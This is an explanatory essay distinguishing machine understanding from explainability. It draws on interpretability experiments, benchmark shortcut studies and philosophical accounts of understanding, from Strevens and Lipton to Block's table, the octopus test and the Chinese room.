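# Machine Understanding and Explainability: What It Is for an AI System to Understand

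## Explaining a machine versus a machine that understands

Machine understanding is an AI system's own grasp of something, such as a language, a game, a disease or the way objects fall. Explainability is the degree to which people can get reasons or causes for what an AI system does. An explainable system is one that a person understands, while machine understanding, if it exists, belongs to the machine. Discussions of AI often mix the two topics because both are about understanding. Doctors could follow every step of a diagnostic program that has no grasp of disease, and a program with an excellent grasp of disease could work in ways that nobody can follow.

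Explainability has been a research topic since at least the 1970s, when programmers built medical advice systems out of hand-written rules and had them display the rules behind each recommendation. It became more pressing once systems that learn from data became dominant, because even the engineers who build them often cannot tell why they produce a given output. One response is interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally, explained in terms people can follow.

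Machine understanding has no agreed definition. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes that a system understands a property of something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in that thing and supports reliable prediction. Other researchers judge understanding only by what the system can do.

The question matters to people deciding whether to rely on a machine. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a doctor who gets an intriguing diagnosis from an AI model in a perplexing case. A score of 95% on a test of medical diagnosis is not enough evidence for her, because a model can earn that score with shortcuts. The model's record on similar cases does not help much either, because which cases count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she wanted to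 find out. They conclude that she needs insight into what the model has understood.

### How current AI systems learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes a number on. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights largely determine what the network does with an input. During training, a computer runs the network on a very large number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and the deeper ones faces or objects. Programmers don't choose these patterns, so an engineer can have every weight on file and still not know how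 the network reaches its answers.

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Most people use a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software.

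Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. The questions often resemble the training data, so a model can score well by using any pattern the two share, even one irrelevant to the subject. A harder test uses cases unlike the training data. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 medical questions whose answers depended on a picture and replaced each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct, leaving the wording unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read, but a drop this large suggests that the model had relied on familiar pairings of picture and answer.

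### Three relations in one diagnosis

People tend to confuse three relations, all of which occur in one medical case: a person may understand the machine, the machine may understand the world, and the machine may explain itself or the world to a person.

Queloz and Beckmann discuss an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The patient was a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom the doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the description didn't mention.

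The model could have reached its answer in two ways. It might have linked the words of the description directly to words that often appear near them in medical texts, or it might have gone from the symptoms to preeclampsia and then to preeclampsia's other symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues traced the activity inside the model and found that it passed through features, patterns of activity that stand for a concept, corresponding to preeclampsia. When they suppressed those features, the model's leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which points to the rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system.

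The researchers came to understand the machine. They would have understood it just as well if they had found the direct route, but they would have learned that the model was parroting. So a person can understand a machine well and find that it understands nothing. Whether the model understands preeclampsia is a question about the model and the disease, and the researchers' findings are evidence for answering it.

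Suppose the doctor asks the model why it suggested visual disturbances. The model might answer that preeclampsia can affect eyesight, which explains the disease and is true however the model arrived at its suggestion. It might instead describe its own reasoning, but that description is faithful only if it correctly reports what produced the suggestion. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. The doctor may also find an explanation clear without understanding either the disease or how the model produced its answer.

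The three relations happen to agree reasonably well in the preeclampsia case, but they don't have to. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model outscored the leading commercial models that could see the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also produced plausible explanations, some of them indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The researchers knew the decisive fact about this model, which is that it never received an image. It therefore cannot have understood the X-rays the radiologists saw, and its accounts of what the images showed cannot have been faithful. Asadi and colleagues argue that neither a high score nor a fluent explanation is enough to show that a model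 has used an image, though they do not conclude that models never use images.

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, could accurately show which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a recommendation. But the rules often left out the medical reasons behind them, so a doctor could see exactly how the program had reached its advice without learning why the advice was good. For example, one rule kept the antibiotic tetracycline from young children without giving the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain teeth that are still forming. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 on why this simple rule was so difficult to understand.

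### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The X-ray model is an easy case, since it lacked the images altogether. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, offer a harder one with two imaginary systems. Each takes in a number of seconds and gives the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances, one for each of a limited number of times. EQUATION computes

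d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds the formula gives 19.6 metres. It ignores air friction, so real objects fall somewhat less far than it predicts, whereas measured distances have the friction built in. On the same test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the items correctly and EQUATION 76%.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all of these facts but disagree about which system understands falling more deeply. Dr Benchmark says LOOK-UP, because performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode says EQUATION, because it captures how distance depends on time, which the table leaves implicit at best. Running the same test again would not change either scientist's mind.

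Dr Decode and Dr Benchmark disagree about whether the test score is part of what understanding is or only evidence of it. Dr Benchmark thinks it is part of understanding. Dr Decode thinks it is only evidence, in the way that a high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever, though a faulty thermometer can give the same reading when there is no fever.

Chen and colleagues point out that a person who thinks understanding is an ability, and so judges by performance, can also prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP, provided that the ability has to extend to new cases. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP cannot answer a question about two and a half seconds, whereas EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. It is hard to know how far the ability extends. Success with steel balls does not show whether EQUATION understands falling objects in general, feathers included, and further tests leave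 the same doubt about untested cases. Inspecting the formula helps, because it determines an answer for every time anyone might enter. But having the right formula matters little if the system does not use it properly. People hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, whatever that person's brain encodes.

Besides its score, LOOK-UP has the advantage that its entries, if they are real measurements, connect it directly to real objects falling through air. Chen and colleagues think this might give it some understanding of a narrow target, though hardly of gravity. That seems right. EQUATION has the better claim to understand how things fall, and LOOK-UP comes out ahead only if the score on that one test is all that matters.

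Real benchmarks raise the same problem. Gu and colleagues selected 175 medical questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the picture. Without the pictures, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, when guessing among five options would give 20%. The researchers then replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9% with the pictures, but fell to exactly 20% without them. Apparently the model had been drawing on associations between questions and familiar sets of options, which is closer to LOOK-UP than to EQUATION. The large gain from the pictures shows that it also used them, so its ordinary score mixed the two, and we can't tell from that score alone how much each contributed.

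### Judging the claim that a system understands

Chen and colleagues set out a procedure for any question of the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T a target. The first step is to say what S is, and they distinguish four levels. The medical questions in this table adapt their examples.

| Level | What S is | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Base | A general type of system, before anyone trains a particular one | Do language models understand medicine? |
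| Trained | A particular model after training, with its weights fixed | Does Claude 3.5 Haiku understand preeclampsia? |
| Embedded | A trained model with resources it can draw on while running | Does Claude 3.5 Haiku, with access to a medical database, understand preeclampsia? |
| Distributed | Several models, tools or people taken as one unit | Do the doctor and the model together understand this patient's illness? |

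Evidence of understanding at one level does not necessarily apply to another. A doctor and a model may together understand an illness that neither understands alone, much as a scientific community may understand something that no single member does. The levels can also be hard to tell apart, since many products that look like one model send each request to whichever of several models suits it.

The next step is to specify T, because medicine, preeclampsia and the further symptoms of preeclampsia are very different targets. Then we say what understanding T would consist of. It could be having the right internal model, having certain abilities, or some mixture, perhaps with a further requirement about the system's history or conscious experience. We then compare the claim with the evidence. If the evidence does not support the whole claim, we narrow S or T until it does, and only then give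 a verdict.

When the procedure is applied to the preeclampsia experiment, S is one trained model and T is the connection between preeclampsia and some of its symptoms. If understanding consists in having the right internal model and using it, the experiment supports the claim that S understands T, because the researchers found the connection inside S and the answer changed when they interfered with that connection. But they traced only one answer, so Queloz and Beckmann hold that the experiment can justify only local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. Someone who thinks understanding consists in abilities would want to see many more cases. On either view, the experiment does not show that language models understand medicine.

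The procedure also exposes assumptions that go unnoticed when people test other people. A high mark in the bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers, is decent evidence that a person understands the law, because people who earn one usually have relevant knowledge and experience and can apply them to new problems. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored in the top 10%. Chen and colleagues note that its mark reflects no experience of legal practice and may not reflect the ability to generalize that the exam measures in humans. The mark may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding for GPT-4 than for a person.

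Several kinds of evidence bear on machine understanding. Conceptual argument can clarify what would count as understanding, but not whether any machine has it. Theorems can establish what can and cannot be learned from a given kind of data, if their assumptions hold. Tests of learning methods show whether a method finds the right causes in cases where researchers already know them. Behavioural experiments show what a system does on the cases tried, and experiments on its internal representations can show whether a particular one helps produce that behaviour. Studies of explanations can test whether an explanation is faithful and whether people learn from it. Studies of moral judgement and advice can measure how closely a system's verdicts match people's and how its advice affects them, but a system can match people's verdicts without grasping why an act is wrong.

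## How philosophers separate understanding from explanation

In Jonathan Lear's reading of Aristotle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with *episteme* knows a thing and also grasps "its cause or explanation". An explanation in this sense is an answer to a why-question, usually a set of statements about causes or laws. Grasping an explanation is harder than copying or reciting it, and philosophers disagree about what grasping involves and whether understanding always requires grasping an explanation.

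Most philosophers who write about understanding mean what Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, calls explanatory understanding, such as understanding why the sky is blue. People also speak of understanding a whole subject or system, such as Roman history or the New York subway, which means seeing how its parts depend on one another.

An older German contrast uses "explanation" and "understanding" differently. In the late nineteenth century, Wilhelm Dilthey held that the natural sciences explain events through causes (*Erklären*), while historians understand people through what their actions mean to them (*Verstehen*). Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist and philosopher, brought the contrast into psychiatry in 1913. On his view, a doctor might explain a patient's delusions by a brain disease, but understand the patient's jealousy by seeing how it grew out of his situation.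 In machine learning, researchers can explain an output by the weights and the training data. To understand it in Jaspers's sense, they would have to see it as growing out of something the machine believed or wanted, which assumes that it has beliefs or wants. The German contrast is therefore about how people make sense of a machine, while the more recent debate is about what it takes to grasp why something happens, whether in human affairs or in nature.

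### Understanding as the grasp of an explanation

Strevens (2013) gives the most direct account in *No Understanding without Explanation*. On his "simple view", a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. They must grasp both that the facts in the explanation hold and how those facts together explain the phenomenon, for instance by logically entailing it.

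Someone can know an explanation without understanding what it explains. Strevens imagines a person who knows Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and who has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws, which describe the orbits of the planets. She knows every statement in the explanation and knows that the argument works. But if she has little idea what Newton's second law means, or can't see how the entailment goes, she doesn't understand why the planets move as they do. Strevens thinks she lacks a direct mental apprehension of the facts. He declines to analyse this apprehension and calls its nature perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. Anyone applying the simple view to a machine would therefore have to test whether it grasps the facts without an account of what grasping is.

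In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa treats explanation as the ideal of understanding. People may understand something by other means, but he judges their understanding against what they would have gained from knowing a good and correct explanation.

### Lipton's cases without an explanation

Khalifa was answering Peter Lipton, who defended the opposite view in "Understanding without Explanation" (2009). Lipton identified understanding with the benefits an explanation brings: knowledge of causes, of what had to happen, of what could have happened, and of how different phenomena fit together. If people can get these benefits another way, they can understand without an explanation.

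One of Lipton's cases is the orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and travel backwards against the stars. Someone who turns the crank of an orrery and watches the Earth overtake Mars can see why, even if she can't put it into words. A scientist who becomes expert at running a complicated machine may likewise know what each adjustment will do without being able to state it. Scientists also learn from worked examples to treat a new problem like one they have already solved, often without being able to say how the two are alike. He concluded that understanding, unlike an explanation, can be tacit.

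Lipton also used an argument of Galileo's. Suppose heavier objects fall faster, and a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Both can't be true, so how fast things fall can't depend on how heavy they are. Lipton counted this as understanding why the result must hold, although the argument gives no cause and only shows that the alternative is impossible.

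A less convincing case is a rigged boxing match. Baker, the much better boxer, has agreed to lose in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton thought knowing about the fix helps us understand why Able won. That knowledge shows why Able was bound to win, but it leaves out the punch that won him the fight.

Khalifa replies that in every such case some correct explanation would provide the same understanding and more. For example, someone who knows that gravity pulls harder on a heavier stone, and that the heavier stone is proportionally harder to accelerate, can reject the idea that Galileo refuted and also knows why the two stones fall together. Strevens answers the orrery case differently, arguing that the person at the crank grasps an explanation but can't articulate it.

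That reply makes the dispute partly about the word "explanation", since Lipton would not call something an explanation until someone had made it explicit. All three accept that a person can understand why Mars seems to go backwards without being able to say why.

### What grasping adds to knowing

A more useful account of grasping describes what a person who grasps an explanation can do. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student is asked why global warming happens, and she answers that it is because of the increase of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Her answer is correct, but it may be all she knows about the subject.

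James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, holds that an explanation has to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) asks, for example, what would happen to global temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Someone who understands the climate can work out that the eruption would cool the Earth for a time, because the particles it threw up would reflect sunlight. The student's sentence doesn't mention sunlight, so she can't work this out from it.

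Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016) breaks grasping down into six abilities, which Beisbart lists in full in *Digging deeper with deep learning*. A person who understands why something is so must also have a correct belief about what explains it. The table applies Hills's list to the student, assuming the student has memorized her answer and nothing else.

| Ability on Hills's list | The case of global warming | Can the student do it? |
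|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow a scientist's account of how carbon dioxide traps heat | Only if it is the sentence she learned |
| Explain in her own words | Describe the process without the textbook's wording | No |
| Infer the outcome from the cause | Conclude from rising carbon dioxide that the Earth will probably warm | Yes |
| Infer a similar outcome from a similar cause | Work out what a smaller rise in carbon dioxide would do | Only by guessing |
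| Give the cause of the outcome | Name carbon dioxide as the reason for the warming | Yes |
| Give the cause of a similar outcome | Suggest why the Earth might have warmed less | Only by guessing |

An examiner who asked only why the Earth is warming would give her full marks.

By De Regt's own test, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on a theory they find intelligible. A theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculations. Someone with a simple theory of the greenhouse effect can reason that sunlight warms the ground, the ground gives off heat, and more carbon dioxide lets less of that heat escape. The student has no theory to reason with. Intelligibility depends on the user and the period as well as on the theory. In the seventeenth century, most scientists found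 only mechanical contact intelligible, but after Newton's success they accepted gravity acting across empty space.

According to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022), virtually all philosophers agree that someone can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote. They generally attribute this to a missing reasoning ability, but disagree about which one. Some emphasize constructing explanations and others evaluating them, but the most common choice is Woodward's kind of reasoning about what would have happened if conditions had been different. In his earlier reply to Lipton, Khalifa put the rote learner at the bottom of a scale, with a little understanding and much more to gain. That seems a fair description of a student who knows what her memorized sentence means, but not of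 someone who learned it in a language she doesn't speak.

### Whether understanding has to be true

EQUATION, the imaginary program that calculates how far an object falls, ignores the air. Its formula is therefore false, strictly speaking, of every object that falls through air. Scientists use such deliberate falsehoods all the time and call them idealizations. A standard one is the frictionless plane. A block sliding down a slope without friction accelerates at

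a = g sin θ

where θ is the angle of the slope and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With friction the formula becomes

a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ)

where μ measures how strongly the surfaces grip. On a slope of 30 degrees the frictionless formula gives 4.9 metres per second squared. With a very slippery surface (μ = 0.02) the true figure is about 4.7, but with a rougher one (μ = 0.3) it is only about 2.4.

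Some philosophers hold that a false explanation can't give anyone an understanding of why something happened. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a man who thinks vandals burned down his house doesn't understand why it burned down, because the cause was faulty wiring. Strevens makes the same point about creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They don't understand how the canyon formed, however well they grasp their own story.

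Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Physicists have since replaced Newton's theory with a more accurate one, yet it would be absurd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. Catherine Elgin calls idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and argues that a model need only be true enough for the purpose at hand. Others take a middle position and require only that the central claims be true.

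Strevens keeps the requirement of truth by distinguishing the literal content of an idealized model from what scientists use it to claim. A physicist who sets friction to zero is claiming that friction makes no difference to the fact she wants to explain, not that the slope has no friction. Her claim is true if she wants to explain why blocks speed up faster on steeper slopes, because they do so with friction as well. It is false if she wants to explain why a block on a gentle slope stays where it is, since friction holds it there.

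The man with the burned house can't make this defence, because his false belief is about the cause itself. Elgin and Strevens would agree about nearly all these cases, but they differ over whether the falsehood itself contributes to understanding or only the truth behind it. Strevens's version has the practical advantage that people can check it, by varying the factor the model leaves out and seeing whether the fact they are explaining changes.

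### Explaining an opaque network

Truth became important in AI because the most accurate networks are opaque, meaning that nobody can follow how they get from input to output. In his 2019 paper, Páez argues that researchers in explainable AI have the wrong goal. An explanation in the philosophers' sense must be true, and people can't give a true explanation of an opaque network's particular output because they can't find out what produced it. Páez concludes that researchers should instead aim for understanding, which does not have to meet so strict a condition.

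Páez compares the tools he favours to a subway map, which distorts distances but has to get the lines, stations and connections right. One of these tools is a surrogate model, a simpler model, such as a short series of yes-or-no questions, that roughly reproduces the network's behaviour. How simple it should be depends on the user, since doctors and parole officers, for example, won't train as computer scientists. Páez also complains that researchers call anything that makes a network clearer an explanation, which threatens to trivialize the word. Skow, in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, likewise warns against judging theories of explanation by the idea that an explanation is whatever produces understanding.

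Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher disagree with Páez's starting point. In "What is Interpretability?" (2021), which Páez discusses at length in *Axe the X in XAI*, they argue that the standard philosophical accounts of explanation already apply to neural networks. They consider four accounts, two based on laws and two on causes or mechanisms. The oldest is Carl Hempel's, in which scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. To explain why a network labelled a picture "cat", they would deduce the label from the network's structure, every weight, the numbers that encode the picture, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable label. The list may be enormous, but Erasmus and colleagues insist that an explanation is still an explanation when it becomes more complex.

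Páez objects that Hempel's laws have to be general, whereas a list of weights describes one artefact. The causal accounts need physical processes, and he thinks a network's calculations are causal only by analogy. He also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings would make equally good predictions. This last objection is weak, because an engineer who has the trained network on file can read its weights, even if the training data doesn't settle which weights a network ends up with.

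Erasmus and colleagues therefore seem right that a true derivation of the output often exists, whether or not Hempel's name for it fits. But nobody could use a derivation with billions of steps to answer one of Woodward's questions in their head. Erasmus and colleagues themselves concede that added complexity can make an explanation harder to understand. Their best argument that networks can be explained thus relies on an explanation that nobody grasps, so Páez's advice to aim at understanding largely stands.

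Simplified explanations bring back the worry about truth. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, considers a popular method called LIME. Suppose that a network turns down a loan application. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different salary or a different debt, and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple equation to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily:

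score ≈ a + b × salary + c × debt

If salary and debt are on comparable scales, the sizes of b and c show which of them mattered more to the decision. Critics object that this is a rationalization. The network doesn't calculate anything like this equation, and the equation sometimes gives a different decision on the same application.

Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they prevent understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet students learn something real about pressure and temperature from it. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and reproduction is asexual. These idealizations keep a model simple, show which factors don't matter, and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. Fleisher argues that LIME can do the same for a network. In one case it showed that a program for telling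 wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the photographs.

This shows that a simplified explanation can provide understanding, but not that any given one does. A physicist knows roughly when friction becomes too large to ignore, whereas a loan applicant doesn't know how far he can trust the equation beyond his own case. Páez adds that just repeating the sampling can change LIME's results, and that users learn which features mattered but not why. Strevens's check applies here too. If LIME leaves out a feature, someone can change that feature in the original application and see whether the network's decision changes.

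### Learning about the world through an opaque model

Scientists often care less about a network itself than about what it might teach them about diseases or the weather. Emily Sullivan argued in "Understanding from Machine Learning Models" (2022) that what they can learn is limited less by the network's opacity than by what she called link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from health records. She thought scientists could make progress by gathering evidence for the link, even if the network stays opaque.

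Beisbart is more sceptical. He considers a scientist who trains an ordinary network, gets a prediction from it, and knows little else about how it works. To understand why the predicted event happens, she must have a correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and be able to reason with it. Beisbart argues that she usually fails at the start, because she can't tell whether the network contains an explanation.

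His main example is weather forecasting. Weyn and colleagues (2021) trained a set of 32 networks with almost no weather science built in, and their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. The scientist can say only that the network correctly turns today's measurements into later ones, so if today's are right, the forecast is right too. This argument doesn't rely on any law or cause. A conventional forecasting program is also too complex to follow step by step, but its builders know that it uses the physical laws governing the flow of air.

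An apparent exception is a network that Lemos and colleagues (2023) trained on planetary orbits and used to recover Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers had built two of Newton's laws of motion into the method and designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies.

He does accept that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times. Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) ran a machine learning model of the Earth's temperature with and without human influence on the climate, and the model reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. This is good evidence that human influence caused the warming, provided that the model is accurate and no overlooked cause varies along with human influence. Scientists need to know a good deal about the climate already to check these conditions.

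Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate evidence that a model tracks real patterns from evidence that it contains an explanation. Beisbart seems right that a doctor can't learn why a patient is ill from a single Deep Patient prediction, however reliable the network is. Sullivan's concern is still valid, because doctors would learn nothing about disease from even a fully transparent model if no evidence connected it to real patients.

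### One without the other in a machine

Beisbart asks what neural networks do for human understanding and sets aside whether they understand anything themselves. But the distinctions in this debate allow a machine to understand something without being able to explain it, or to explain it without understanding it.

A machine might explain without understanding. Language models train on text full of correct explanations, so a model could reproduce the student's sentence about carbon dioxide, or a much better one, and still be unable to say how a large volcanic eruption would affect the climate. By Hills's and de Regt's tests, it would not understand global warming. Experimenters have reported models that explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. A program could also give the right reason why an act is morally wrong but fail to recognize that reason in a new case.

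A machine might also understand without being able to explain. EQUATION outputs distances but can't state its formula, so even if it understands falling, it can't tell anyone why things fall as they do. Lipton would accept this possibility, since he thought understanding could be tacit, and Strevens doesn't require people to be able to articulate what they grasp. Hills includes explaining something in one's own words among her six abilities, so on her account EQUATION could at best have part of what it takes to understand why.

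Lipton's orrery does not settle whether such a machine is possible, because the person turning the crank is the one who understands. Nobody thinks the orrery itself understands the planets, even though it has the right structure inside it.

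## Four accounts of what makes a machine understand

The orrery raises the question of what else a machine would need to count as understanding. Chen and colleagues sort the proposals into two core accounts and two further requirements. Understanding consists in what a system has inside it on model-based accounts, and in what it can do on ability-based accounts. Either kind can also require the system to have the right history or conscious experience. Philosophers have imagined cases that test each idea.

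### A model that the system uses

Supporters of model-based accounts often appeal to world models. A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of part of the world and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. A world model of an epidemic, for example, might preserve who lives near whom and who can infect whom.

The standard problem case is a person who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, under which the pull between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Suppose a brain scan shows that a man's brain encodes the law, but whenever anyone asks him about a satellite that moves twice as far away, he answers that the pull halves. If having the right model were enough for understanding, he would understand gravitation despite repeatedly getting this wrong.

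The usual reply is that the model has to affect what the system does, which the definition of a world model already requires. This excludes the man who has the law in his head but never uses it. It doesn't so easily exclude the orrery, whose gears move its planets. Chen and colleagues also ask whether the requirement implicitly makes understanding depend on abilities. To some extent it does, but a system can use a model without succeeding every time. A tired physicist who applies the right law but misreads a distance still understands gravitation, even though her answer is wrong.

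### Abilities and the giant table

The ability-based account goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is in their head. Alan Turing's test for machines takes a similar approach. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

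In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block tried to refute the best version of this view he could construct, which defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He wrote "capacity" because people who are paralysed, or who pretend to be stupid, are still intelligent.

Block then imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine can chat sensibly about anything for an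 hour, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it types, such as a pun.

Block compares his machine with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant roughly having thought or reason, but his machine is just as much a problem for the view that understanding a conversation consists in being able to hold one.

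The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that he is attacking a definition, and a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. A defender could add to the definition that the machine must not rely on such an explosive search. Block replies that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so the defender has already given up the idea that only abilities matter.

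Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A judge could look for its inability to discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their list, or to say anything once the hour is up. Block had replied that a castaway who has missed twenty-five years of news can be intelligent, and that people can't keep talking forever either.

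Block seems right that the ability alone isn't understanding. But a real machine couldn't store the 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations in his table, so to answer such a range of questions it would have to generate its replies from something much more compact, such as general rules. A wide range of abilities is therefore good evidence of structure inside a real machine. A high score on a narrow test is much weaker evidence, because a table of a few thousand answers might be enough to get it.

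### History and the octopus

Someone who adds a requirement about history thinks it matters how a system acquired its model or its abilities. For example, a program for sorting pictures might put one in "class 949". To find out what class 949 is, Chen and colleagues suggest looking at the pictures people put in that class when they prepared the training data, which were pictures of strawberries.

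The best-known thought experiment here is from *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

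The octopus gets by while the conversation is small talk. When A describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts, it can reply that this is a cool idea, because B used to say such things. But the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it couldn't build the catapult and report how well it works. Finally, when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help her. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the words without what they are about) cannot learn meaning.

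One reply is that the words in the training text already refer to things through the people who wrote them. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, yet people can talk about him because they learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to him. A language model could join such a chain by training on what people have written. By the same reasoning, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts because A has handled them. Critics say the right connection to the world also requires perception and action, or an intention to communicate, which they think language models lack.

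The reply may be correct about reference without showing that the octopus understands anything. A child who has only heard Napoleon's name can ask who he was, and her question is about Napoleon even though she understands almost nothing about him. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an AI therapist has got to know a patient called Alex through many conversations. Alex B., whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. The system seems to understand Alex and not Alex B., although it could help either of them equally well. In both examples, history seems to determine who or what the understanding is about, but not how good it is.

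The bear example differs because it involves a prediction about what such a system can do. A current language model can easily suggest how to fend off a bear, since its training text contains plenty about bears and sticks. The octopus may therefore fail as much because the islanders' conversation was limited as because it has never seen a bear. That doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, since they could say that the model's advice, too, has meaning only for the person reading it. Their claim is about systems trained only on form, so it doesn't directly apply to the many current models that also train on pictures.

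### Experience and the Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the most famous argument against machine understanding. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about short stories, and Searle disputed the claim that such programs understood the stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer no, and the program could too.

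Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a story and some questions in Chinese, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't know they are answers. He still doesn't understand a word of the story. A computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

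Block's example covers only machines that look up or mimic their answers, but Searle means his to cover any program, including one with an excellent model of restaurants. His argument concerns intentionality, the property that thoughts and words have of being about something. Chen and colleagues connect the case with conscious experience. A Chinese speaker reading the story plausibly has an experience that the man in the room lacks, and this may be part of why people credit only the speaker with understanding.

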